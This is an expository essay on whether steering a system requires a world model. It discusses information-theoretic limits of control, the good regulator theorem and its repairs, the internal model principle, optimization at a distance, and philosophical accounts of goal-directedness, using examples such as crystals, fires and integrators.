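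Fire narrows the state space of what it burns only under a coarse description, while the entropy of the matter rises. Excluding fires from the conjecture for that reason would also exclude clear cases of steering. A person who burns letters to keep them from the police has a world model and produces the ash on purpose, yet the entropy rises just as it would in an accidental fire. Requiring the entropy of everything involved to fall would exclude even a chess player who steers the pieces toward checkmate. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* points out that the second law and the reversibility of physics prevent any optimizing process from reducing entropy globally. The conjecture therefore has to allow coarse descriptions, and under those a fire narrows the state space whether or not anyone lit it on purpose.

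## How much narrowing is possible without information about the world

A person can burn a whole box of letters without any information about what they say, because the fire turns every letter to ash, but would have to read them to burn only the incriminating ones. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much difference such information can make, and they gave a second proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

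### Blind and sighted policies

The setting has three variables. X is the starting state of some part of the world, A is the action taken on it, and Y is its final state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each starting state. The dynamics give the probability of each final state for every combination of starting state and action.

A policy is blind if the action A doesn't depend on X, so that I(X; A) = 0, and sighted if it does. Control engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control, but *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, uses the plainer names. A blind policy can take the same action every time or toss a coin to choose one. The fixed schedule for erasing a bit of memory is blind, and so is adding Form I seeds to a ritonavir solution without first checking what the solution contains.

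The theorem is

ΔH ≤ ΔH(max blind) + I(X; A)

Here ΔH = H(X) − H(Y) is the narrowing in bits, and ΔH(max blind) is the most narrowing any blind policy can achieve under the same dynamics, from any starting distribution. A policy that exceeds this maximum must have at least one bit of information about the starting state for each extra bit of narrowing.

Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones illustrate the two terms. If earplugs cut the pressure of every sound wave to a tenth, they narrow the range of pressures at the eardrum at any moment by log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. They do this for any sound, without any information about it. Noise-cancelling headphones have some padding, but they also pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy of it. Playing a fixed wave would shift the range of pressures without shrinking it, so the extra narrowing depends on matching the wave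 to the sound. To cut the pressure to a tenth of what the padding lets through, the headphones need at least 3.3 bits of information about the sound at that moment.

The proof sorts the possible cases by action. Consider only the occasions on which the policy takes one particular action. The starting states on those occasions have their own distribution, usually narrower than the overall one. A blind policy that always took this action would have exactly the same effect on that distribution, so the narrowing can't exceed the blind maximum. Averaging over all the actions gives

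H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH(max blind)

Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(Y) is at least as large as H(Y|A). The inequality therefore still holds when H(Y) replaces H(Y|A). Adding I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X|A) to both sides gives the theorem.

### Three small worlds

A system with eight equally likely states, labelled 000 to 111, starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. If every state ends up in 000 whatever anyone does, every policy removes all 3 bits, and reading the digits before acting can't remove any more.

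Suppose the action is also a string of three digits, and the dynamics combine it with the state by XOR, which writes 0 where two digits agree and 1 where they differ. For example, state 101 and action 100 give 001. Any fixed action only reshuffles the eight states, so a blind policy removes no uncertainty. Acting at random is no better, and it would add uncertainty if some states were more likely than others. But a policy that copies the first two digits of the state and puts 0 for the third turns the first two digits of the result into 0. Only the third digit remains uncertain, so the policy has used 2 bits of information about the state to remove 2 bits of uncertainty.

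Touchette and Lloyd analysed a world of this kind that has a single digit and an unreliable sensor to read it. If the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the sensor misreads it 11% of the time, the sensor provides half a bit of information and the policy removes half a bit of uncertainty.

A third world combines the other two. The dynamics first merge the states in pairs, by setting the last digit to 0, and then XOR the result with the action. The merging alone gives a blind policy 1 bit of narrowing. A policy that copies the first digit gets 2 bits in total, and one that copies the first two digits gets 3. The narrowing depends on which digits the policy copies, not only on how many. A policy that copies only the last digit also has 1 bit of information, but it achieves no narrowing because it writes back the digit that the merging erased.

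Attractors show that a process can narrow the state space without information about the world. A person can freeze a bucket of water by leaving it outside on a cold night, without knowing where any molecule is. Attractors do not refute the weaker claim that narrowing the state space further than the dynamics would unaided requires information about the world. For this claim, "unaided" must still allow help that does not depend on the current state, such as lighting a match.

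A blind policy removes bits without using information about the world, but removing them still releases heat. In the draining world, Landauer's bound requires at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. In the XOR world, every action is reversible and need not release any heat. But a sighted policy leaves a copy of the digits in the controller's memory, and erasing that copy before the next use releases at least as much heat per bit. Touchette and Lloyd compare such a controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that lowers the entropy of a gas by using information about its molecules.

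### Holding a chaotic system in place

In some systems, uncertainty grows unless a controller keeps taking in information. The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). At r = 3.7825, the value Touchette and Lloyd used, x varies chaotically over a wide range. The map leaves one value, about 0.736, unchanged, but it multiplies small deviations from that value by about 1.78 at each step. Uncertainty about x near this point therefore grows by log₂ 1.78, or about 0.83 bits, per step.

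A controller that can change r only slightly must take in at least about that much information at every step to hold x near 0.736. In their simulation, the controller measured x and adjusted r in proportion to x's distance from this target. It kept x close to the target from step 50 to step 150, and chaos returned as soon as they switched it off. The dynamics confine x to a strange attractor without any information, but a controller needs a continual supply of information to hold x at one point there.

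The restriction to small changes in r matters because a controller that could set r below 1 would need no information to make x shrink toward 0 from any starting point.

### When the bound reveals little

The blind maximum has to cover all starting distributions, including ones that never occur in practice. *Proof Explained* shows why with a guessing game. A computer picks a string of five binary digits, and a player enters a guess. If the two match, the result is 00000. Otherwise, it is a random string other than 00000.

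Suppose the computer's string is equally likely to be 11111 or 11110. A player who sees it can always match it, and so uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of uncertainty. The best blind player guesses wrong half the time, which raises the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 3.5 bits. The player who sees the string therefore does about 3.5 bits better with only 1 bit of information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its baseline is the most uncertainty a blind player could remove under any starting distribution. That maximum is 0, reached when the string is always the one the player enters, since there is then no uncertainty before or after.

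This generous baseline makes the theorem true but often weak. In a gentler version of the game, a wrong guess leaves the computer's string unchanged, and the blind maximum is 1 bit. A policy that sees four of the five digits, and always guesses 1 for the fifth, reduces the uncertainty from 5 bits to 2.83. The policy has 4 bits of information, but the theorem guarantees only 1.17. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the guaranteed figure rises to 3 bits, and in the harsher game it rises to the full 4. So a policy's success is stronger evidence that it has information when wrong actions have worse results.

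In a strongly contracting world, the theorem may reveal nothing about what someone knows. The bomb that flattened a town removed 4,000 bits of uncertainty about its buildings, so if someone could set off such a bomb, the blind maximum is 4,000 bits. Builders who turned every building into a school would also remove 4,000 bits. They would have to know a good deal about the town to do it, but the theorem could not show that they knew anything, because it measures only how narrow the final range of states is, and that range is equally narrow whether every building becomes rubble or a school.

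*Proof Explained* suggests taking account of the target by giving each final state a utility, a number for how good it is. But simply replacing the fall in entropy with the gain in average utility doesn't work. For example, a blind policy for opening safes always tries the same combination, so its best starting distribution is one in which every safe has that combination. It then opens every safe, and no sighted policy can gain more than that.

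### Information without a model

Even when the theorem guarantees that a policy has information about the state, the policy may not suit the dynamics. Suppose the eight states are numbered from 0 to 7, and the dynamics add the action to the state, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 7. A policy that copies the state doubles it. States 0 and 4 then both lead to 0, states 1 and 5 both lead to 2, and so on, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. A policy that adds whatever is needed to reach 8 always ends at 0. Both policies have 3 bits of information about the state, so the theorem can't be used to tell which one fits the dynamics. *Proof Explained* raises the question of whether a similar theorem could detect a policy that models the dynamics.

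The result also depends on where one puts the boundary between the controller and the world. When air slows a swinging weight, it is natural to count the air as part of the dynamics, which puts all the narrowing in the blind term. One could instead call the air the controller and the drag its action. A fixed force would shift every momentum by the same amount and remove no uncertainty, so the blind maximum would be 0. The theorem would then require the drag to carry at least one bit of information about the momentum for every bit of narrowing.

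The drag carries this information, so the theorem holds wherever one draws the boundary. But hardly anyone would call drag a world model, since nothing stores the information.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed their theorem showed that controlling a system well requires modelling it. They added that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings, to the extent that it succeeds in keeping its owner alive efficiently. Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that the paper has over 1,700 citations and that people dispute whether it proves what its title says.

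In the theorem, a system S and a regulator R jointly determine an outcome Z. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, the bird's flight and the hunter's aim determine whether the shot hits. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes H(Z), the uncertainty about the outcome. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulators follow a mapping from S to R, meaning they always respond to a given state of the system with the same action.

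The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state with different actions, and two of them lead to different outcomes. It could then favour the action whose outcome is already more common overall. This would make the outcome frequencies more unequal and lower H(Z), so the regulator wasn't optimal. Every action it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep one and drop the rest.

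Conant and Ashby call the result a model because the regulator's actions are then a mapping of the system's states. They admit that some optimal regulators are not models, but call those unnecessarily complex. In the proof, the unnecessary complexity is random choice between equally good actions.

How much Conant and Ashby's theorem implies depends on the dynamics. In the XOR world, a regulator can guarantee a single outcome only by copying the state, or by copying it and always flipping the same digits, so its actions correspond one to one with the states. In the draining world, every action leads to 000, so every regulator is optimal. The simplest one always takes the same action, which satisfies the theorem because a constant function is also a mapping. So when the dynamics settle without help, a "model" in Conant and Ashby's sense can be constant and contain no information about the system.

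People still cite the theorem in its strong form, as proof that every good regulator must contain a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper about consciousness, fully accepts this reading and counts a thermostat as containing a model of the room's temperature. The 1970 proof doesn't support that reading, because it concerns which actions accompany which states, not what is inside the regulator.

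The theorem also does not require a regulator to aim for any particular outcome. One reader of Harwood's later work on it complained that a small H(Z) does not determine where the outcomes cluster. By this standard, a thermostat that held a living room at exactly −40 °C would be as good as one that held it at 20 °C. Harwood replied that reducing the spread of outcomes is often necessary for achieving a goal, but not sufficient.

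### Repairs and generalizations

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth set out to repair the theorem. He called its notion of a model "rather silly", because a regulator that receives the system's state and repeats it would count as a model of even a very complicated system. He also objected that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the state. His main complaint was that an optimal regulator with no needless randomness behaves like one that first works out the system's state and then acts on it, but needn't contain any such step.

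In Wentworth's first repair, the regulator receives only an observation related to the system's state, and its objective is to maximize expected utility. Wentworth showed that the simplest optimal regulator responds identically to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the state. For example, a captain might learn of a storm by radio or from a flag on shore. If both messages imply the same probabilities for the weather, the captain should steer the same course.

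Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also holds for a regulator that minimizes entropy, because its choices interact. Suppose it always produces outcome 1 after one observation and outcome 2 after another. If the two observations are equally common, the outcome is certain after each one but has 1 bit of entropy overall. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves that the result holds, even when chance also affects the outcome. The proof varies the response to one observation while keeping the others fixed, and shows that mixing two actions never gives less entropy than using the better one alone. Harwood agrees with Wentworth that such theorems are about behaviour, and points out that in some settings a good regulator responds the same way to every observation.

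*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares the theorem with the internal model principle, a separate result from control theory about regulators that cancel a whole class of disturbances, and then proposes a version of its own. It measures success by

Δ = K(outcome without the regulator) − K(outcome with the regulator)

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the outcome. A regulator is good only if Δ is above zero. In the draining world the outcome is just as simple without the regulator, so nothing there qualifies. Like the blind term in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, this stops a regulator from getting credit for what the world does anyway.

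Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, allow trivial models. They consider the joint states of a regulator and its surroundings. The regulator is good if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the two never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. The observer takes a regulator in a given internal state to believe that its surroundings are in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set.

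A detective whose beliefs change with every clue passes this test, but so does a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues give the basin of attraction of a fixed point as an example of a set that a system never leaves. So if success means keeping a ball inside the rim, a valley is a good regulator, with the permanent "belief" that the ball is somewhere inside. They stress that such a model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, so their theorem can't show that a regulator has the distinct internal part that Wentworth wants. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice to start designing a regulator by building a model.

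Wentworth's second repair comes closest to requiring a real model. The regulator receives information in two rounds and can carry only a memory of the first into the second. The memory must be as small as possible while still allowing optimal decisions, and the second round can set any of a wide range of tasks. For example, a courier might read the morning's traffic reports, keep a few notes and learn the destination only later. If every difference in the likely traffic matters for at least one destination, the notes must preserve them all. Wentworth proved that the smallest sufficient memory is equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the state of the system, given the first round of information.

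This result specifies what the memory must contain but not how it is encoded. It also assumes a separate memory from the start, which is part of what the conjecture about steering was meant to establish. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) similarly derives predictive memory from good average performance on a range of prediction tasks. Such theorems don't apply to a growing crystal, because it has no such memory and nobody sets it tasks.

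## Which disturbances a physical process absorbs, and how far its influence reaches

However many bits crystals and fires remove, they are counterexamples to the conjecture only if they do so robustly and at a distance.

No system is robust against every disturbance. *The ground of optimization* measures a system's robustness by how many of its dimensions can be disturbed without changing where it ends up, and by how large a disturbance it absorbs along each. A ball in a valley recovers from changes in its position and speed, but a ridge across the slope will stop it, and the ball won't roll if someone reshapes it into a cube.

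A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the ridge, and could presumably push a cube. But flipping a single bit in the robot's memory may disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Hardly any change that small would keep a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley on its own. Flint still calls the valley with the robot more robust, and he treats the difference as one of degree.

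That ranking makes sense only if disturbances to the ball and the valley matter more than disturbances to the robot. Wentworth's premise implies that they do, because it separates the system that steers from the things it steers. Recovering from damage to oneself is a different ability, and it doesn't seem to require a model. A tree cut off at the base can grow a whole new trunk, which Flint thought no machine of 2020 could match.

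### A steady push

A shove changes the state of the ball but leaves the forces on it as they were. A steady wind changes the forces. Let q be the ball's distance from the bottom, and suppose the valley pushes it back with a force kq, as a spring would. Under a constant push F, the ball comes to rest where the two forces balance, at

q = F/k

If k is 2 newtons per metre and F is 0.1 newtons, the ball settles 5 cm from the bottom. The ball returns to that point after every shove, so the point is still an attractor, but it is in the wrong place.

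A motor could help by pushing back with a force k′q, proportional to the error. The ball then rests at F/(k + k′), which is half a centimetre from the bottom if k′ is 18. A stronger motor would reduce the error further but could never remove it, because at zero error the motor would exert no force. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) makes the general point that error feedback alone makes the final error small only if the controller reacts very strongly to small errors.

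An integrator removes the error completely. It keeps a running total z of the error over time, and the motor pushes back with a force Kz:

ż = q

The ball can stay at rest only if the total stops changing, which happens only at q = 0. There the motor's force Kz exactly cancels F. The controller does not need the wind's strength or the valley's steepness as inputs.

A controller could also measure the wind directly and push back equally hard, but if its motor delivered 5% less force than intended, the ball would end up 2.5 mm from the bottom. With the integrator, the integrator's total grows until the weaker motor pushes hard enough.

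Adding the integrator can make the ball swing more and more widely. If the ball has mass m and friction resists it with a force c times its speed, this happens when K is larger than ck/m, because each correction then overshoots by more than the last.

The integrator counts as a model of constant disturbances because the two obey the same law. A constant push satisfies Ḟ = 0, and an integrator satisfies ż = 0 when its error input is zero. If the push grows at a steady rate r, a single integrator leaves a permanent error of r/K, which is 2 cm for r = 0.01 newtons per second and K = 0.5 newtons per metre-second. Removing this error requires a second integrator that integrates the output of the first. If the push oscillates at a fixed frequency, the controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

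Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that this kind of matching is necessary in linear systems. Any regulator that still removes the error after small changes in the system's parameters must use feedback from the regulated quantity, and its feedback loop must contain a suitably duplicated model of the dynamics that generate the disturbances.

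An integrator can even overcome some barriers. Suppose a ridge holds the ball 10 cm from the bottom and gives way only to a force of 0.5 newtons. The valley supplies 0.2 newtons, and with K = 0.5 the motor's push grows by 0.05 newtons every second, so the ball crosses the ridge after 6 seconds. The motor is then pushing with 0.3 newtons and the ridge no longer resists it, so the ball heads for a point up to 15 cm beyond the bottom and comes back only as the integrator's total runs down. If the barrier were an immovable wall, the integrator could not get the ball past it, though the robot could look for a way round.

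Freezing water resembles the valley without a motor. Stirring it only delays the ice, but dissolved salt acts like a steady push and keeps the freezing point lower. Sea water begins to freeze at about −1.9 °C, and no process in the water brings the freezing point back to 0 °C.

### Does the integrator deserve the name "model"?

Wonham also gives a version of the principle that covers nonlinear systems, using only sets and functions. It has four assumptions:

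- Internal stability: in the long run, the state of the outside world determines the state of the controller and of the thing it controls.
- Perfect regulation: the whole system stays within the target set.
- Error feedback: while regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its current state.
- Detectability: different states of the outside world lead to different sequences of controller states.

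It follows that every state of the outside world has its own controller state, and the two change in step. For example, suppose the wind repeatedly blows left, left, right, right. A controller that cancels it perfectly receives no error signal, so it must produce the opposite pattern unprompted. To do this it needs four internal states, one for each stage of the wind's cycle. Two states, "push left" and "push right", would be too few, because the controller must push right again after the first push right but push left after the second. Wonham illustrates the idea with Mark Twain's teacher on the Mississippi, who told him to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one he could see.

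A reader of Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* (2025) complained that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The reader argued that if the controller runs by itself, and its sequence of states reveals the state of the world, then its current state must also reveal the state of the world. Harwood agreed that this sounded about right, but replied that the theorem's proponents also claim that real controllers meet the assumptions when they work as intended.

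In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) doubt that the principle's assumptions generally hold. If there is noise and the target set allows some error, a controller has to keep reacting to stay within the margin, so it never runs by itself. They also find it hard to justify assuming that each state of the outside world goes with exactly one state of the whole system. This fails, for example, if the controlled object can settle in either of two valleys under the same conditions. Without that assumption, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself.

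They treat a model as a relation between two systems that a designer can describe from outside, not as a mechanism inside the controller. They prove that an observer can interpret such a controller as having beliefs about the outside world, but only in a weak sense, because its observations never affect those beliefs. Virgo and colleagues proved a similar theorem without any of the principle's special assumptions.

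Harwood's *seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025) objects that the principle requires only a correlation. By this standard, two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, are models of each other. But if someone smashes the clock in Brighton, the one in Aberystwyth keeps running as before, whereas one would expect an agent's world model to change when the world does.

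The philosopher Imran Thobani gives two further counterexamples in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. The first is the suspension spring of a bicycle riding over bumpy ground that gradually levels out. The spring's length matches the height of the ground one to one, and the bicycle meets all four assumptions. But the spring contains information about the ground only while the ground presses on it, so nobody could use it to simulate the ride ahead.

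Thobani's second example would meet an added requirement that the controller work without outside influence. The first wave of the day either throws a radioactive rock high up the beach or drags it down to the seabed, and after that high and low waves alternate. The rock's radioactivity shows how much time has passed, and its position shows whether the first wave was high. The height of every later wave can be worked out from these two facts, yet nobody would say that the rock models the sea. Thobani concludes that a real model must make predictions that an agent or controller can use.

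The integrator does better than the clocks, the spring and the rock. Its total changes when the wind changes. If someone disconnects the sensor so that the integrator reads zero error, the total stays where it is and the motor goes on cancelling the wind. The total also determines what the motor does. This seems enough to call it a tiny model, consisting of a single number and a built-in assumption that the wind won't change. No search process could use it to compare plans, so it falls far short of a world model in Wentworth's sense. Harwood adds that the principle covers only systems already in the target set, whereas steering also includes reaching that set from bad states.

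Even this small model is unnecessary if some error is acceptable. A valley with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre keeps the ball within 1 cm of the bottom against a push of 0.1 newtons, and it stores no information. Wentworth's premise is about a small set of states, not a single exact state, so the internal model principle cannot establish his conclusion. Robustness makes a model likely only when the disturbances are too strong or too varied for a steep valley to absorb, as in Ruthenis's example of a thermostat that faces a hostile civilization.

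### Distance as a number of layers

In *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), Wentworth notes that one could draw a boundary around a rock and say that it optimizes its own actions, since it always does exactly what it does. To exclude such cases, he counts only influence on things many causal layers away. For example, a person planning a party acts on an event that is still days away.

Most influences fade with distance. A person's hair constantly bumps into air molecules, but far away these collisions have no effect, except perhaps a slight one on temperature or pressure. Wentworth proposes counting as an agent's actions only the part of its influence that survives at a distance. One commenter offered an everyday test, and Wentworth agreed with it. If you put a person in a messy room, you will sometimes find the room cleaner afterwards, but a rock in the corner leaves the room much as it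 would have been otherwise.

The distance criterion excludes the rock but doesn't clearly exclude a crystal. Another commenter objected that bacteria follow chemicals right next to them. Wentworth answered that most agent-like things that last are optimizing their own future state, which is far away in time. A growing crystal's future state is also far away in time.

Wentworth also proved that optimization can only weaken with distance. To measure it, he compares the probability p of each state when the optimizer is at work with its probability r in some reference case, such as when the optimizer acts at random:

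D = Σ p log₂(p/r)

For the marble in the box, p is 1/4 for each of the four bottom slots and r is 1/16, so D is 2 bits, the same as the entropy lost. Now take two neighbouring layers, M₁ and M₂, with M₁ nearer the optimizer. One can split their joint D in two ways:

D(M₁) + D(M₂|M₁) = D(M₂) + D(M₁|M₂)

The second term on the left is zero because the optimizer changes only its own actions, not how the rest of the world responds to them. The second term on the right can't be negative, so D(M₂) is at most D(M₁). The same holds for every later pair of layers.

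Suppose people pass a yes-or-no message along a line, and each of them gets it wrong 1% of the time. In the reference case, the first person is equally likely to say yes or no. Someone who makes sure that the first person says yes exerts 1 bit of optimization on that person's answer. The optimization falls to 0.92 bits at the next person and to about 0.013 bits after 100 people.

### Seeds, fires and infections

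Some influences hardly fade with distance. Pure water can stay liquid indefinitely at −10 °C, but if a seed crystal of ice is added, freezing spreads outward from it until all the water is ice, provided the surroundings keep removing heat. Ice 10 cm from the seed, about 270 million molecular layers away, can have the same orientation as the seed because each new layer lines up with the one before it.

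The seed is a powerful optimizer by the messy-room test, because the water becomes a block of ice with it and stays liquid without it. But did the seed steer the distant water, or only trigger a change that the water was ready to undergo?

Wentworth's theorem helps separate the two. Suppose a technician would normally toss a coin to decide whether to add a seed to a kilogram of this water, but today adds one for certain. That choice is 1 bit of optimization, so its effect on the water can't exceed 1 bit, even though the water loses about 1.2 × 10²⁶ bits of entropy as it freezes. With a coin toss, the water would still have frozen half the time, losing just as much entropy each time. The narrowing comes from how the water responds, which is the same in both cases.

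The result depends on the reference case. If no seed would have fallen in without the technician, the reference probability of adding one is zero, so D at the first layer is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. One could instead compare the outcome with the chance that the water freezes unaided. Even if that chance were one in 10⁸⁰, the seed's presence would account for only 266 bits.

Another way to measure the seed's influence is to count the outcomes one could choose between by changing the seed. Specifying its orientation to within a degree takes about 20 bits, and the whole block can inherit that orientation. Semiconductor manufacturers therefore use seeds to set the orientation of silicon crystals. With a drug such as ritonavir, the seed can also select the crystal form. An ice seed triggers far more narrowing than the perhaps 20 bits it controls, but it cannot make the water freeze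 into a different substance.

A forest fire offers even less choice, because the place where the match falls makes little difference to the ash. A match releases about 1,000 joules, while a hectare of forest floor with 2 kg of dry litter per square metre releases about 300 billion joules when it burns. If lightning would have burned one such forest in eight this summer anyway, someone who makes sure that this one burns exerts 3 bits of optimization.

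The spread of a pathogen also depends on how many people are susceptible. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new ones in the twentieth round. But if half the population becomes immune, the same pathogen infects only one more person per case on average, and the outbreak stops growing.

All three fronts absorb small disturbances. Ice grows back where someone chips a piece off the front, a forest fire burns on around a felled tree, and isolating one patient rarely ends an epidemic. But a glass wall stops the ice, a wide enough river can stop the fire, and a pathogen can't reach an island that nobody visits. These barriers stop a front as the ridge stops the ball. A person who wanted to burn the forest across the river could use a map to plan a way over.

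### Does brute force count?

Adam Jermyn responded to the nuclear bomb example by requiring actions to be specific to the starting situation, which rules out brute force. Another commenter under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, tailcalled, thought that optimization might be possible only where a process has enough "energy" to control what lies below it, and that a bomb literally supplies this energy. Seeds and matches need to supply less energy than a bomb, because the water or the wood already contains it.

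Whether Jermyn's condition also excludes a fire depends on where we draw the system's boundary, as with the drag on a swinging weight. A match does the same thing in every forest, but a fire front moves faster uphill and turns with the wind, so what it does depends on where it is. The fire front would therefore meet a loose requirement that actions depend on the situation.

A stricter test is to swap responses between situations and check whether one that worked in the first would fail in the second. For this test, the boundary is drawn around what someone introduces, such as the match, the seed or the pathogen. A match that lit one dry forest would also have lit the next, and a seed that froze one flask would have frozen another. The integrator's responses can't be swapped this way, because the force that cancels an east wind would double the error from 5 cm to 10 cm in an equally strong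 west wind.

This test does not assume the conjecture's conclusion, because it requires a system to have some information about its situation, the least that a world model needs, but not a model or a search process. The integrator passes with one stored number. The test excludes some real planners, such as a general who chooses a bomb because it will work whatever the enemy does. Excluding them makes the conjecture less general but not false, because it doesn't have to cover every system that contains a model.

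The harder cases are systems that pass the test without an obvious model. One is a pathogen that evolves as immune systems adapt to it. Jermyn likened it to another of Flint's examples, an animal species that spreads out and changes the places it colonizes. Over generations, natural selection adapts the organisms to the conditions they meet. Jermyn found this the most confusing of Flint's cases. He thought one could say that natural selection has a world model, since DNA is adapted to the world, and that it does a very short-sighted kind of planning. But saying so requires so many caveats that he suspected world models and planning were the wrong concepts.

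Flint replied with an artificial version. Each day, a computer sends out simple robots to collect a resource, and the next day it sends out more robots like the ones that did best. The robots have no world model, and it is hard to locate one in the system as a whole, yet the system gradually adapts its behaviour to its surroundings.

Flint then made the process faster. The computer uses video from the robots to train a predictor of how well a given behaviour will work, and searches for behaviours with high predicted performance. This version clearly has a world model and a search process, but they were added to speed up something that already worked without them. If that is typical, robustness and distance are not enough for the conjecture, and its premise may also need a limit on how long the steering can take.

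## Whether the target is fixed by physics or chosen

A time limit might exclude evolution, but it would not exclude crystals, because a flask of very cold water can freeze within seconds. The usual reason for denying that crystals steer is that nothing chose the lattice. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The end state of a freezing liquid follows from physical law and the conditions around it.
2. Steering requires a target that could have been different while the means of reaching it stayed the same.
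3. So freezing is not steering.

A courier illustrates the second premise, since the same van and driving skills would have taken the parcel to another street if that street had been on the label.

The first premise is true, but it is also true of the courier. Brains obey physics, and if physics is deterministic, the state of the world this morning already fixed where the parcel would be tonight. The relevant test must be how the outcome responds to small changes in conditions. If someone had written the label slightly differently, the parcel would have arrived just as reliably somewhere else, and the courier needs no free will for this. The argument therefore works only if no comparably small change would give a crystal a different end state. It also needs a reason to think that steering requires this sensitivity to small changes, which Kwa's premise does not mention.

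### Goals that come from a program

In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), the biologist Ernst Mayr calls a process teleomatic if natural law alone brings it to an end. Hot iron cools until it reaches the temperature of its surroundings, a falling stone stops at the ground, and a river reaches the sea. Each has an end but no goal, and Mayr considers it a mistake to ask what they are for. He calls a process teleonomic if a program, meaning coded or prearranged information, controls it and leads it toward a goal. His examples include migration, courtship and the development of an egg into an adult.

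A program is a material thing that exists before the process begins, so a future goal doesn't have to act backwards in time. The program also obeys the laws of physics, but Mayr argues that describing the process by those laws alone is misleading, as it would be for a computer, because it leaves out the information and the instructions.

Critics replied that by this standard almost anything has a program, perhaps even a dropped stone, since it predictably falls. Mayr answered that, by that reasoning, a stone that kills someone in the mountains would have had a program for killing. He added that the laws of radioactive decay act on every lump of uranium alike, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique.

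The philosopher Ernest Nagel raised further objections in lectures in 1977, which Patrick Suppes summarizes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012). Nagel argued that people don't normally mention programs when they define goal-directed behaviour, and that having a program isn't enough to make behaviour goal-directed. The knee-jerk reflex has a program, but it doesn't persist when something gets in its way. Mayr later wrote that some reflexes do have goals, such as closing the eye when something approaches it, but that the knee jerk seems to be just an irrelevant property of certain nerves.

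Nagel also doubted that anyone could apply Mayr's distinction between closed programs, whose instructions are all in the DNA, and open ones, which experience completes. A gosling hatches with a program for following a parent but learns what to follow from what it meets afterwards. Even if the distinction is hard to apply in general, the gosling fits the second premise well, because with the same eyes and legs it would have followed a goose or a person, depending on which it met.

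Ordinary freezing is clearly teleomatic, but a seeded solution is harder to classify. A seed of ritonavir Form II is a material thing that exists before crystallization starts and determines which crystal structure grows. Another sample of the same drug may contain a different seed. Mayr requires a program to contain instructions as well as a blueprint, and a seed seems to contain only the blueprint. A seed can also specify only more of itself, whereas DNA specifies proteins that look nothing like DNA.

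### The pendulum problem

Nagel preferred to define goals by behaviour. As Mark Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel called a system plastic if it can reach its goal from different starting points or by different paths, and persistent if it adjusts when something pushes it off course. The mechanism that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water is both plastic and persistent. When drinking raises the proportion, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release less.

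These are also the marks of an attractor, so a pendulum coming to rest and a marble in a bowl qualify too. Nagel admitted that the label would then fit almost every process and be superfluous. To exclude the pendulum, he required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, so that any value of one is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others at the same moment. If a pendulum of weight W hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back with a force

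W sin θ

so the size of the disturbance fixes the size of the correction. Nagel contrasted this with a steam engine that has a Watt governor, whose arms spread as the engine speeds up and thereby reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can go with any spread of the arms. The construction of the machine links the two, not a law of nature. A growing crystal seems to fail along with the pendulum. A molecule in the wrong place has weaker bonds, and those same weak bonds let it shake loose.

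Bedau argues that Nagel's condition fails on every reading. If it requires only that several independent variables affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it when the band's length changes with temperature. If it requires several independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet meets it. If the disturbance and the correction must themselves be independent, the kidneys don't meet it, because in a healthy animal the correction matches the disturbance. Nagel's last version allowed such a match as long as the system's own structure produces it. But a marble in a bowl meets that version too, since it returns to the bottom only while the bowl is intact. Requiring a complicated link between disturbance and correction doesn't help either, because one can complicate a pendulum endlessly, for instance by making the rubber band's temperature depend on the number of vehicles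 on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau concludes that the marble's rolling serves no goal because nothing has value for the marble. If a creature kept its balance with an organ that worked like a marble in a bowl, the marble would roll as before, but its rolling would serve a goal because it would be good for the creature. A plant and a whirlpool in a draining bath both need a supply of water, but water is good only for the plant, because only the plant can be better or worse off.

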